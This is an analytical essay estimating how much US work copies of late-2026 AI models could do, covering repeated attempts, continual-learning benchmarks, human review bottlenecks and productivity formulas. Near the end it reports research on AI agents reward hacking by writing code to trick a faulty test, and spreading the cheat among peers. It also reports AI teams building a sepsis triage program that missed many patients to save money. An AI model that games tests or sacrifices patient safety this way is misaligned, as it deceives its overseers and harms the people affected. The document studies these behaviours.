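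These projects met nearly all the conditions under which more copies help. Mathematicians had already worked out the arguments, much as Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for their puzzle. The proofs divide into thousands of smaller statements, so agents could work on many of them at once. Lean rejected faulty steps with almost no human effort, so a failed attempt wasted only computation. People still had to check that the theorem they stated in Lean was the one they meant.

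Outside mathematics, software comes closest to meeting these conditions. Parts of AI research also meet them, but much other work does not. METR's researchers had no use for the tests that models designed for them, and producing many more would only have added to their reading. According to Newsroom America, METR's update leaves open how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is hard to measure.

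### Older models with many attempts against newer ones with few

All the mathematical results came from the newest models available, some of them unreleased. They show what many copies of a very strong model can do, but they are weaker evidence that many copies of a weaker model could have done the same. The strong models could still be copied if scaling stopped today, so the results count in favour of the claim that many copies of today's AI could transform the economy. But they can't show that more copies would substitute for the next improvement in ability.

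Brown and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2024, on SWE-bench Lite and with the same scaffold for every model.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |

Five attempts by the weaker model beat one attempt by either of the stronger ones, at less than a third of the cost. But the three models were fairly close in ability, and the result depends on the tests identifying the working solution. Brown and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, using equal computation. The smaller one solved more of the school-level mathematics and formal proofs, while the larger one almost always did better on programming-competition problems. Many attempts by a smaller model can beat fewer attempts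 by a larger one when both are capable of the task, but they lose when the task is near the limit of the smaller model's ability.

GPT-5 solved around two thirds of METR's tasks of about two and a quarter hours at least once in repeated runs. METR's curve, fitted to Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons, gives that model a 73% chance of completing a task of the same length on the first attempt, though the wide uncertainty about its 50% horizon means the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. METR added Opus 4.6 to its measurements about six months after GPT-5. By this rough comparison, half a year of model improvement raised success on these tasks about as much as repeating each task several times, without requiring anyone to work out which attempt had succeeded.

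This test is indirect. It used few tasks and different scaffolds, and GPT-5 might have solved some of the tasks it failed every time if it had been given hundreds of attempts. The older model also fares worse in the comparison as tasks get longer, because it has no realistic chance on a growing share of them. Epoch AI has similarly observed that reinforcement learning has given models abilities that their predecessors could not match with any amount of extra computation.

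These results allow a rough estimate of how much repeated attempts could raise the share of work that today's models can do. For GPT-5, six attempts raised success on METR's tasks by about a third, from 50% to 66%. If the same gain applied to a fifth to a half of the work the models can usefully attempt, the estimate of 10% to 25% of US working hours would rise to about 11% to 29%. That fraction is a guess at how much of the work produces results that a computer or a person can quickly recognise as good, which nobody has measured. A larger increase would require better ways of recognising good work, or ways of dividing ordinary jobs into pieces as clearly defined as a move in a puzzle or a line in a proof.

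## Whether workers that do not learn on the job can replace employees

Employees usually get better at a job during their first months in it. A model with frozen weights has the same abilities on its thousandth task as on its first, and running more copies doesn't change that. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience on the job. Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that existing AI can't replace office workers without it.

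### Patel's argument

Before writing his June 2025 essay, Patel spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He asked models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these tasks are short and involve only text, which should suit a language model.

A new human assistant might also start at five out of ten, but would improve. Patel thinks people's usefulness comes less from raw intelligence than from building up context, examining their own failures and picking up small efficiencies as they practise. His editors became very good by noticing what he and his audience liked, without anyone having to design a training exercise for each part of their work.

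Models do improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, he had to rewrite its first few paragraphs because they were bad, but its suggestions then became useful. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. People usually try to fix this by saving notes or a summary for the next session, but Patel doubts that notes can convey tacit skill, the kind people have but can't fully put into words. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and gives written advice to the next, who has never played. Even in programming, where most of the knowledge is already text, Anthropic's agent Claude Code would undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

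Patel concluded that models would do many subtasks tolerably but could not hold a job. He estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped, which is a judgement based on this argument, not a calculation. On this argument, a model that does 30% of everybody's tasks might not take anybody's whole job. But a firm could also reassign the tasks, so that seven people who know the business, helped by the models, do the work of ten. Those seven would supply the experience, and the models would need much less of their own.

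### Training, memory and other replies

Bricken's answer is that firms can collect data on each white-collar task and train models on it. In December 2025 Patel responded with a story from a dinner. A biologist had been deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought it wouldn't be worth the trouble, because the model would have to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need another round of training.

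Whether such training pays off depends on how many employers can share it. Suppose it costs $20,000 and saves a laboratory 100 hours a year, worth $50 an hour. One laboratory would recover the cost in four years, and a thousand laboratories sharing it would recover it in about a day and a half. Bricken is therefore probably right about skills that many employers need, such as bookkeeping and using common software, and Patel is probably right about the habits of a particular firm. They disagree about how much of a typical job consists of such habits, and neither offers a measurement.

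Greenblatt accepted much of Patel's essay but denied that reinforcement learning differs in kind from the way people learn at work. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Developers could train a model the same way, using feedback from colleagues and the model's own assessment of the outcome. Greenblatt thinks this works worse for current models because they judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more examples to learn the same lesson. These differences of degree are shrinking, but they can still determine whether a firm uses the technology, because no manager will correct an assistant thousands of times to teach it one preference.

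Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses, such as becoming confused or handling long tasks badly, usually limit agents before a lack of learning does. This fairly described the models of mid-2025. Models' time horizons on METR's software tests have since grown from a few hours at most to about a week, so a lack of learning is more likely to be the main limit now than it was then. Greenblatt's reply doesn't support Bricken's forecast either, since Greenblatt doubted that massive automation would come without further progress.

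Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argued that current models would be transformative even if they never learned on the job, because people would redesign their work to suit what the models can do. Patel could give each new session examples of his rewriting. A programmer could record the reason for an improvement in the code, where the next session would read it. Mowshowitz added that the saxophone teacher in Patel's analogy could bring back the same student in the same state as often as necessary, with hundreds of thousands of tokens of advice.

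Mowshowitz also pointed out that employers spend years training people but put very little effort into preparing an AI for a particular job. This makes sense while models improve quickly, because a better model may soon make the effort pointless. If scaling stopped, employers would no longer have that reason to wait. This is a strong reply to Patel's estimate, which concerns a halt in scaling, but it depends on methods that Mowshowitz expected a good team to find and had not tested.

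### What tests showed by late 2026

Models can't know the particulars of a workplace in advance, so they have to get them from experience. In *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), frontier models answered questions about particular set-ups of websites and business software. Without records of earlier sessions, the best model got 14.1% right, although the models knew a lot about the public versions of the same software.

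Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks should need fewer queries as it goes along. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so some of its memories become wrong. They ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question, and calculated

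gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A gain of 100% would mean that the system had learned everything it lacked through experience. The best system gained an average of 25.4% across the six tasks.

| Model | Gain with the full history in view | Gain with notes the model writes for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
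| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Two of the three models tested with both methods learned more from the full history than from their own notes, which fits Patel's doubts about summaries. Dedicated memory software didn't help much. With GPT-5.4, one such system matched the full history and another gained only 8.6%. Agents often stuck with early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong. The sequences were only tens of problems long. Six months of work at a real job would not fit into a model's context, and condensing it repeatedly has risks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which a model kept consolidating notes. The notes helped at first but eventually made the model do worse than it did with no memory.

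*SCLATE* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Agents worked through 30 simulated workdays, and those with any kind of memory scored higher than those with none. But adding a separate memory product to an agent's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a memory system made by their own company. Agents handled 97 requests from simulated bank customers four times each. After a failure, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate, averaged over all four attempts, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The first attempts came before the lessons, so the later ones must have succeeded about 45% of the time. The written notes produced this improvement without any change to the weights. But the requests were identical each time, and the agent still failed more than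 half of the later attempts, even though it had seen the answer to each request it had got wrong.

Memory systems often don't bring up a stored fact when it matters. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), they answered up to 100% of direct questions about stored facts but at most 16% of questions to which a stored fact was indirectly relevant. An assistant like this could tell you that a client is allergic to peanuts and still book the client a table at a satay restaurant. Models also have trouble building and updating their memories. In *DyadMem* (2026), they answered 79% to 96% of questions when given the right memories. When they had to build and search the memory themselves, open-weight models averaged 48% and proprietary ones 57%. They should have kept about four in five of the memories they deleted.

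The test most like a job is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks in fields from finance to life sciences, each made up of five assignments that build on one another. Claude Opus 5, with one chance to revise after feedback, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Missing one item on a checklist of about 27 was enough to fail an assignment. The researchers didn't run the same agents with their memories wiped between tasks, so the results can't show how many failures came from poor learning. Opus 5's pass rate fell from 86% on the first assignments to between 66% and 85% on those it reached at each later stage, but the later assignments also had longer checklists.

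In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argued in late November that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Video editing tests more than learning, though, because an editor also has to watch hours of footage and operate software on a screen, which models do poorly for other reasons. Earlier that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel had forecast superintelligence by 2030. That forecast relies on AI automating AI research and producing better models, so it doesn't imply that copies of GPT-6 would be enough to transform the economy.

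### Larger training runs or a new method

A scaling halt would prevent models from learning on the job if that ability requires larger training runs. If it requires only a better method, researchers could find one during the halt and apply it to existing models.

The tests give some support to the second possibility. Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained more from experience than Opus 4.7, although the margins of error overlap, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash clearly gained more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models were not consistently better at updating their memories in *DyadMem*. The choice of scaffold made a large difference. The same six models completed 11 percentage points more of the *Continual Learning Exam* with one scaffold than with another.

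People are also evidence that a method for learning this efficiently is possible. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation in a lifetime, and in 2025 expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, over 3,000 times as much. If that estimate is anywhere near right, learning as efficiently as a person doesn't require more computation than developers already have.

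Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes that AI that can learn continuously is within reach. A neural network that trains on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. Sutton and Javed have a financial interest in this claim because they founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

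But models have gained an ability to learn through scale before. GPT-3, which was far larger than its predecessor, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Patel expects continual learning to develop as gradually as that ability did, with a crude version first and human-level learning five to ten years after December 2025. Kokotajlo gave even odds of it by the end of 2028, and described a transition in which developers fine-tune a model on its recent work every week and later every day, a process in which no single run has to be large.

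A new method seems the more likely answer to me, though the evidence is indirect. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, and nobody has shown a large model learning a job over months as a person does. If a method is enough, neither side's usual position is right, because copies of today's models lack an ability that most jobs require, but the new method would supply it rather than larger training runs. The outcome would depend on what the halt allows. If researchers could keep improving algorithms, they might remove the limit within a few years. If nobody could change a model's weights, models would have to rely entirely on memory systems to learn on the job.

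A successful method would also make copies much more valuable. Patel points out that they could pool what they learn, so that one model would in effect practise every job at once. But he expects diminishing returns. Each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from its work, but he doubts the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

However, learning would reduce the number of copies the chips can run. The Blackwell chips produce about one-twelfth as many tokens a second when each request includes 128,000 tokens of history instead of 25,000. If every employer had its own version of the weights, copies working for different employers could not share the large batches that make inference cheap, though developers could avoid most of this loss by training only a small set of extra weights for each employer.

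The estimate that today's models could do 10% to 25% of US working hours already accounts for their lack of continual learning, because it comes from models that lacked it. Better use of memory could raise the estimate. If models can usefully attempt about half of US work, the estimate means that they finish 20% to 50% of that half. If memory closed a quarter of the remaining gap on half of the work they can attempt, the range would rise to about 15% to 28% of working hours. The quarter is the best result from Asawa and colleagues, and the half is a guess at how much work recurs often enough, and with clear enough feedback, for an agent to learn from it. This gain overlaps with the gain from repeated attempts, since both fix some of the same failures.

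These figures are shares of tasks, and the share of whole jobs is smaller. Patel's limit of a quarter of white-collar employment still looks reasonable for models that don't learn on the job, given how the newest models performed in Epoch AI's trials.

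## Human checking as the limit on unreliable AI workers

The estimate that today's models could finish 10% to 25% of the work in US working hours leaves out the time people spend checking the results. If an AI succeeds half the time, the employer still has to find out which results are good. Running more copies adds to the checking without adding people to do it.

### How checking limits output

If a person checks every result and redoes the failures by hand, a one-hour task takes c + (1 − p) hours of human time, where p is the AI's success rate and c is the checking time in hours. Compared with working entirely by hand,

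output per person = 1 / (c + 1 − p)

Output rises only if p is greater than c. Checking time should include time spent writing instructions, because people who do the task themselves don't have to write any.

If the AI succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's agents did on research tasks, and checking takes a fifth as long as the task, a person spends 0.74 hours on each one-hour task and produces 1.35 times as much as before. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time and checking takes three minutes, the person spends 0.1 hours per task and produces ten times as much.

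Most of that difference comes from the success rate. Checking becomes the main limit only once the AI rarely fails. Raising p to 95% while c stays at 0.2 would multiply output by 4. With p still at 46%, cutting c to 0.05 would multiply output by only 1.7, and even cutting c to zero would multiply it by only 1.85, because people would still redo more than half the tasks.

If people still check everything, checking limits output even when the AI never fails. Output per person is then 1/c times the old level, however many copies run, where c is the time needed to check a task as a fraction of the time a person needs to do it. That is five times the old level when c is 0.2 and 20 times when c is 0.05. At 12 minutes a task, a full-time checker gets through 40 one-hour tasks in a day, which is the output of five AI workers. The 10 to 100 million AI workers that existing chips could run would therefore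 need 2 to 20 million full-time checkers even if they made no mistakes. With a success rate of 46%, checking their work and redoing the failures would occupy 7 to 74 million people.

Spare copies can also try a failed task again. If attempts are independent and a person checks them one at a time until one is right, human time per task is c/p, and output in the first example rises from 1.35 to 2.3 times the old level. More copies could not raise it further, and even 2.3 is optimistic because a model that has failed a task once will often fail it again.

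### Errors that the check misses

People also overlook mistakes. Let m be the share of failures that a checker misses, and L the number of hours it takes to put a missed failure right later. Then

human time per task = c + (1 − p) × (1 − m + m × L)

The last column of the table assumes that checkers miss one failure in five and that each one costs five hours.

| Success rate | Checking time | Output per person, no missed errors | Output per person, with missed errors |
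| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46% | 0.2 hours | 1.35 times | 0.85 times |
| 80% | 0.2 hours | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 0.05 hours | 10 times | 7 times |
| 100% | 0.2 hours | 5 times | 5 times |

In the top row, missed errors turn a gain into a loss, but the employer won't notice until the errors are found. Before then, output appears to be 1.6 times the old level, which is higher than with perfect checking because people redo fewer tasks. Work done by hand contains errors too, so a fair comparison would count only the additional ones.

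### Trials with experienced developers

The best-known measurement of the time AI saves, after counting time spent checking, used models that are now old. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task, and most used it through the code editor Cursor. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the checking model, that would mean c exceeded p by 0.19.

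METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less (METR, 2026), but both confidence intervals include zero. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

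Surveys give larger numbers. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work, the median answer was that they did tasks three times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard of little use. Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how far the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

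### Queues and tired reviewers

Programmers normally have a colleague read each change before it goes into the product. This makes software the best place to see what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the analytics firm Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes. The average change was 154% larger, review took 91% longer, and the number of bugs rose by 9%. These figures imply that the teams changed about five times as much code to complete about a fifth more tasks, so the volume of code is a poor measure of output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies that its researchers more than doubled their output. But the calculation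 assumes that each line is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

The queues persisted in summer 2026. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Compared with before AI, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that colleagues who submit code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

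Reviewers also used to save time by skimming the work of colleagues they trusted and reading only beginners' work line by line. Now they can't tell how much of a change its author wrote or even read, so one interviewee reviews everything "as if an intern has written the code". Nearly half of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, about twice as many as said this happened less often. In the checking model, c goes up when the person who submits the work can't answer questions about it.

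Public records of open-source projects show what reviewers did without relying on their memories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while reviewers' comments per line fell to between 36% and 46% of the earlier rate. Multiplying these changes suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on almost three times as much code. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell below 30%, compared with about 80% for ordinary changes made without AI.

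Attention seems to decline within individuals as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents in 2025. The reviewers approved 28% of changes at the start of their experience with agents and 42% at the end, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The agents improved during those months, which could justify more approvals. However, the reviewers who became more lenient were also the ones who commented less, and the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust, but they had no measure of the code's quality.

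So m probably rises with the number of copies, even when the checkers are careful, because the same people have to check more results.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this problem to the whole economy. In their theory, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of checking the result depends on people:

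cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer sees within milliseconds that a line of code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Checking a long-term decision is expensive even if reading the proposal takes ten minutes, because the checker is responsible for the decision until the outcome is known.

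Employers can safely automate a task if AI is cheaper than a person and checking its work costs less than they are willing to spend. When AI is cheap but checking costs too much, competition pushes them to use the AI anyway. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect it to grow.

Hiring better checkers may not help, because pay can rise faster with experience than speed does. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with twice the experience needs half the time but earns 2.8 times as much an hour, so each check costs 41% more. Experts may also become rarer, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and employers are giving beginners' work to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Among the developers in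 Newman's survey, 62% said reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor, and 19% disagreed.

The theory is useful for sorting tasks, but it doesn't estimate how much work is affordable to check. Its central equation also doesn't include its main constraint, which is that checkers can't keep pace as employers run more copies. In the equation, useful AI labour equals the share of tasks that are affordable to check multiplied by total AI labour, so twice as many copies would do twice as much verified work if the share stayed the same. The claim that the share falls comes from a separate argument. Checking also takes less time than redoing failures when a model succeeds 46% of the time, at 0.2 hours per task compared with 0.54. Verification is the scarcest input for AI that is already reliable, and today's models are reliable at only a small part of the work people would like to give them.

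### Checking less than everything

The limit of 1/c applies only while people check every result. Skipping the check saves time on average if

(1 − p) × (L − 1) < c

When the AI succeeds 99% of the time and a check takes 0.05 hours, skipping the check saves time as long as an undetected error takes less than six hours to fix. When the AI succeeds 46% of the time and a check takes 0.2 hours, skipping it saves time only if an undetected error takes less than about 1.4 hours to fix.

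An employer can estimate the success rate by checking a random sample. Suppose AI workers complete 100,000 one-hour tasks, and someone checks 300 of them and finds no mistakes. The employer can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At three minutes per check, the sample takes 15 hours, while checking everything would take 5,000, and the sample doesn't need to grow as more copies run. Sampling is the most direct way for a few people to supervise a very large number of AI workers. But the batch could still contain up to 1,000 faulty results, which may be tolerable if the tasks are writing product descriptions, though not if they are calculating drug doses.

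Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to spot-check their staff's understanding of research in a similar way. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the staff responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. If the staff couldn't explain the research, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it. No company has published such a commitment.

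Automatic tests cut human checking time almost to nothing, as proof-checking software already does in mathematics. Somebody has to write the test, but ten hours spent on a test that covers 1,000 tasks add only 36 seconds to each. Tests therefore save much more time on work that copies repeat many times than on one-off jobs. They can also miss many important flaws. METR found in March 2026 that many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, would not be good enough to merge into the actual projects.

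Insurance is another option for work that is too expensive to check. If the AI fails on 1% of tasks and each failure costs as much as three hours of work, covering the loss costs as much as 0.03 hours of work per task, before the insurer's own expenses. A check that takes 0.05 hours would cost more. Catalini and colleagues expect AI firms to compete by selling guaranteed results, with the firm paying when its agents fail. Insurers would need good data on failure rates, though. They would also face a risk that car insurers mostly don't, that a single flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week, because copies of one model make the same mistakes.

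Legal liability has the opposite effect. Firms that don't pay for the harm their AI does to others have little reason to check its work. If the law makes them pay, they will check more, which reduces hidden damage but slows the expansion of AI work.

Firms can also shift some of the checking from reviewers to authors. The developers in Newman's study found it most helpful when their employer gave them time and support for reviews, and when authors had to improve a change with AI before sending it to a colleague. Improving the change first saves the reviewer time, but the author's time also counts towards c.

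### Letting AI check AI

If AI copies could both do the work and check it, human time would no longer limit either. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for handing code review to AI. It contends that people reading code on a screen are badly placed to find AI's mistakes, and that keeping them in the process wastes AI's speed without making the product safer. Some firms agree. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human review of code. However, OWASP, a software security organisation, and the Debian project require human review.

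An AI reviewer catches more errors when it tends to make different mistakes from the worker. Suppose an AI worker fails on one task in ten. A reviewer that approves all the good work and misses a fifth of the failures cuts the error rate among approved results to about 2%. If the reviewer shares the worker's blind spots and misses four fifths of the failures, the error rate falls only to about 8%, yet the employer may trust the results more than before. Catalini and colleagues warn of this false confidence.

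So far, AI review has not lightened the workload of the people who use it. In Newman's survey, 82% of developers had used AI to review code, and most of them thought it made their reviews better and faster. But they found it no easier to keep up with the volume of reviews than developers who hadn't used it. If anything, they found it slightly harder, probably because the most overloaded developers tried it first.

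Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested AI review directly in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. An agent working alone gave priority to the patients, while a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers, leaned towards saving money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the lone agents' programs, which means they missed roughly 17 more of the 28 patients who had sepsis. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

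Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers, who had to approve each part of the program before its author could finish. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap. The agents had divided the job so thoroughly that often none of them ran the finished program on real data, and those that noticed the harm tended to treat it as outside their assignment. The gap closed when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole product and was allowed to change any part of it, and the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start.

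This shows that adding more reviewers achieves little if each looks at only one piece, and employers would most want AI to do the checking on large jobs. It doesn't show that AI reviewers are bad at finding bugs, since the teams' programs did what their builders intended. The researchers objected to the balance those programs struck.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread among AI agents even when an AI reviewer rejects almost every cheat. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only code written to trick it could pass, and the instructions forbade such tricks. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the agents could see one another's work, and 59 of 172 cheated after seeing a cheat, nearly always one the reviewer had rejected. When the record showed a teammate's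 cheat as accepted, 94% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That reviewer was an excellent filter, with a miss rate below 1%, but p fell because agents that copy a rejected trick waste their attempt. A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the type of work. Vaid's reviewer looked for a known kind of cheating in short programs, whereas on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, automated reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold.

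Vaid's experiments suggest some simple precautions. When honest agents posted a warning about the faulty test, the number of cheats in one experiment fell from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Starting each new task with a fresh agent removed most of the carry-over from earlier cheating. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate trap, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

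AI review can therefore replace much of the human checking when the errors are of a known kind and the AI reviewer can see the whole result. A person still has to check a sample of the reviewer's decisions to find out how often it is wrong.

### The time left after checking

The range of 10% to 25% of US working hours would result if employers gave AI between a fifth and a half of all work and half of its attempts succeeded. The median developer in Newman's survey spends 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week, so 0.2 is a plausible value for c where people check everything. If tests, sampling and AI reviewers took over half of the checking, c would average 0.1. Suppose also that checkers miss a tenth of the failures and that each missed failure wastes three hours.

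A one-hour task then takes 0.7 hours of human time. Employers would save 30% of the time on the work they delegate, or 6% to 15% of all working hours. If people checked everything themselves, the saving would be 4% to 10%. A reasonable range is therefore about 5% to 15%. However, only the value of 0.2 is based on a measurement, and that measurement comes from software.

Extra copies would hardly change this range, but a better model would. If 80% of attempts succeeded instead of 50%, with everything else the same, employers would save 13% to 33% of all working hours.

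## Turning automated tasks into economic output

If AI saved 5% to 15% of working hours and people used the freed time as productively as before, the economy would produce about 5% to 18% more. Published calculations of AI's effect on output range from an increase of less than 1% to a hundredfold increase. They make different assumptions about how much work AI can do and how much the work left to people would limit total output.

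### Shares multiplied by savings

Most short-run estimates use Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 10% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 2% less:

gain in productivity ≈ share of costs affected × proportional saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

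Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule by multiplying four numbers and got a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. The last column of the table replaces those numbers with values for the models of late 2026. Half of US work is treated as exposed, employers are assumed to give AI between a fifth and a half of all work, and the net saving is the 30% that remains after failures and checking.

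| Factor | Acemoglu's value | Basis | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings of task descriptions | About 50% |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision | 40% to 100% |
| Saving in labour costs on it | 27% | Average of two trials | 30% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Industries exposed to AI | 57% |
| Rise in TFP | 0.7% | Product of the four | 3.4% to 8.6% |

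The 23% figure is the most out of date. It came from a study of whether it would be worthwhile for firms to build a vision system for a single task, with high upfront costs. A firm can now rent a general model, usually for less than a person's time would cost, so the cost of computing rules out far fewer tasks. The exposure figure is also out of date, because agents can now use software that was mostly hypothetical when the tasks were rated in 2023.

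The saving per task has hardly changed, although the models are far better. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% saving in a writing trial and a 14% saving in a customer support trial. He thought even this might be too optimistic, since both trials covered tasks that are easy to learn. The newer 30% covers much harder work, where failures and checking take up most of what AI would otherwise save. Nearly all of the increase from 0.7% to between 3% and 9% therefore comes from AI doing more kinds of work. The new figures also assume that every employer who could gain from AI uses it, so they are an upper limit for any given decade.

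Other economists had already questioned the inputs. Aghion and Bunel arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a working paper by two Stanford economists. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones, such as faster research. It suggests that even a moderate shift towards computing-based research could double productivity growth. This objection is fair for a forecast about AI in general, but in a scaling halt it matters only if existing models can greatly speed up research.

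### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses the same theorem and gets a much larger number. Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

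Anthropic then matched the conversations to the O*NET list of work tasks. It multiplied the logarithm of each task's speed-up by the task's share of all US wages, then added up the results. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as zero. If the whole economy adopted 2025's models over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points faster each year, about double its recent rate. TFP would grow 1.1 points faster each year, a gain roughly 15 times Acemoglu's estimate. Both calculations use the same rule, so the whole difference comes from the inputs.

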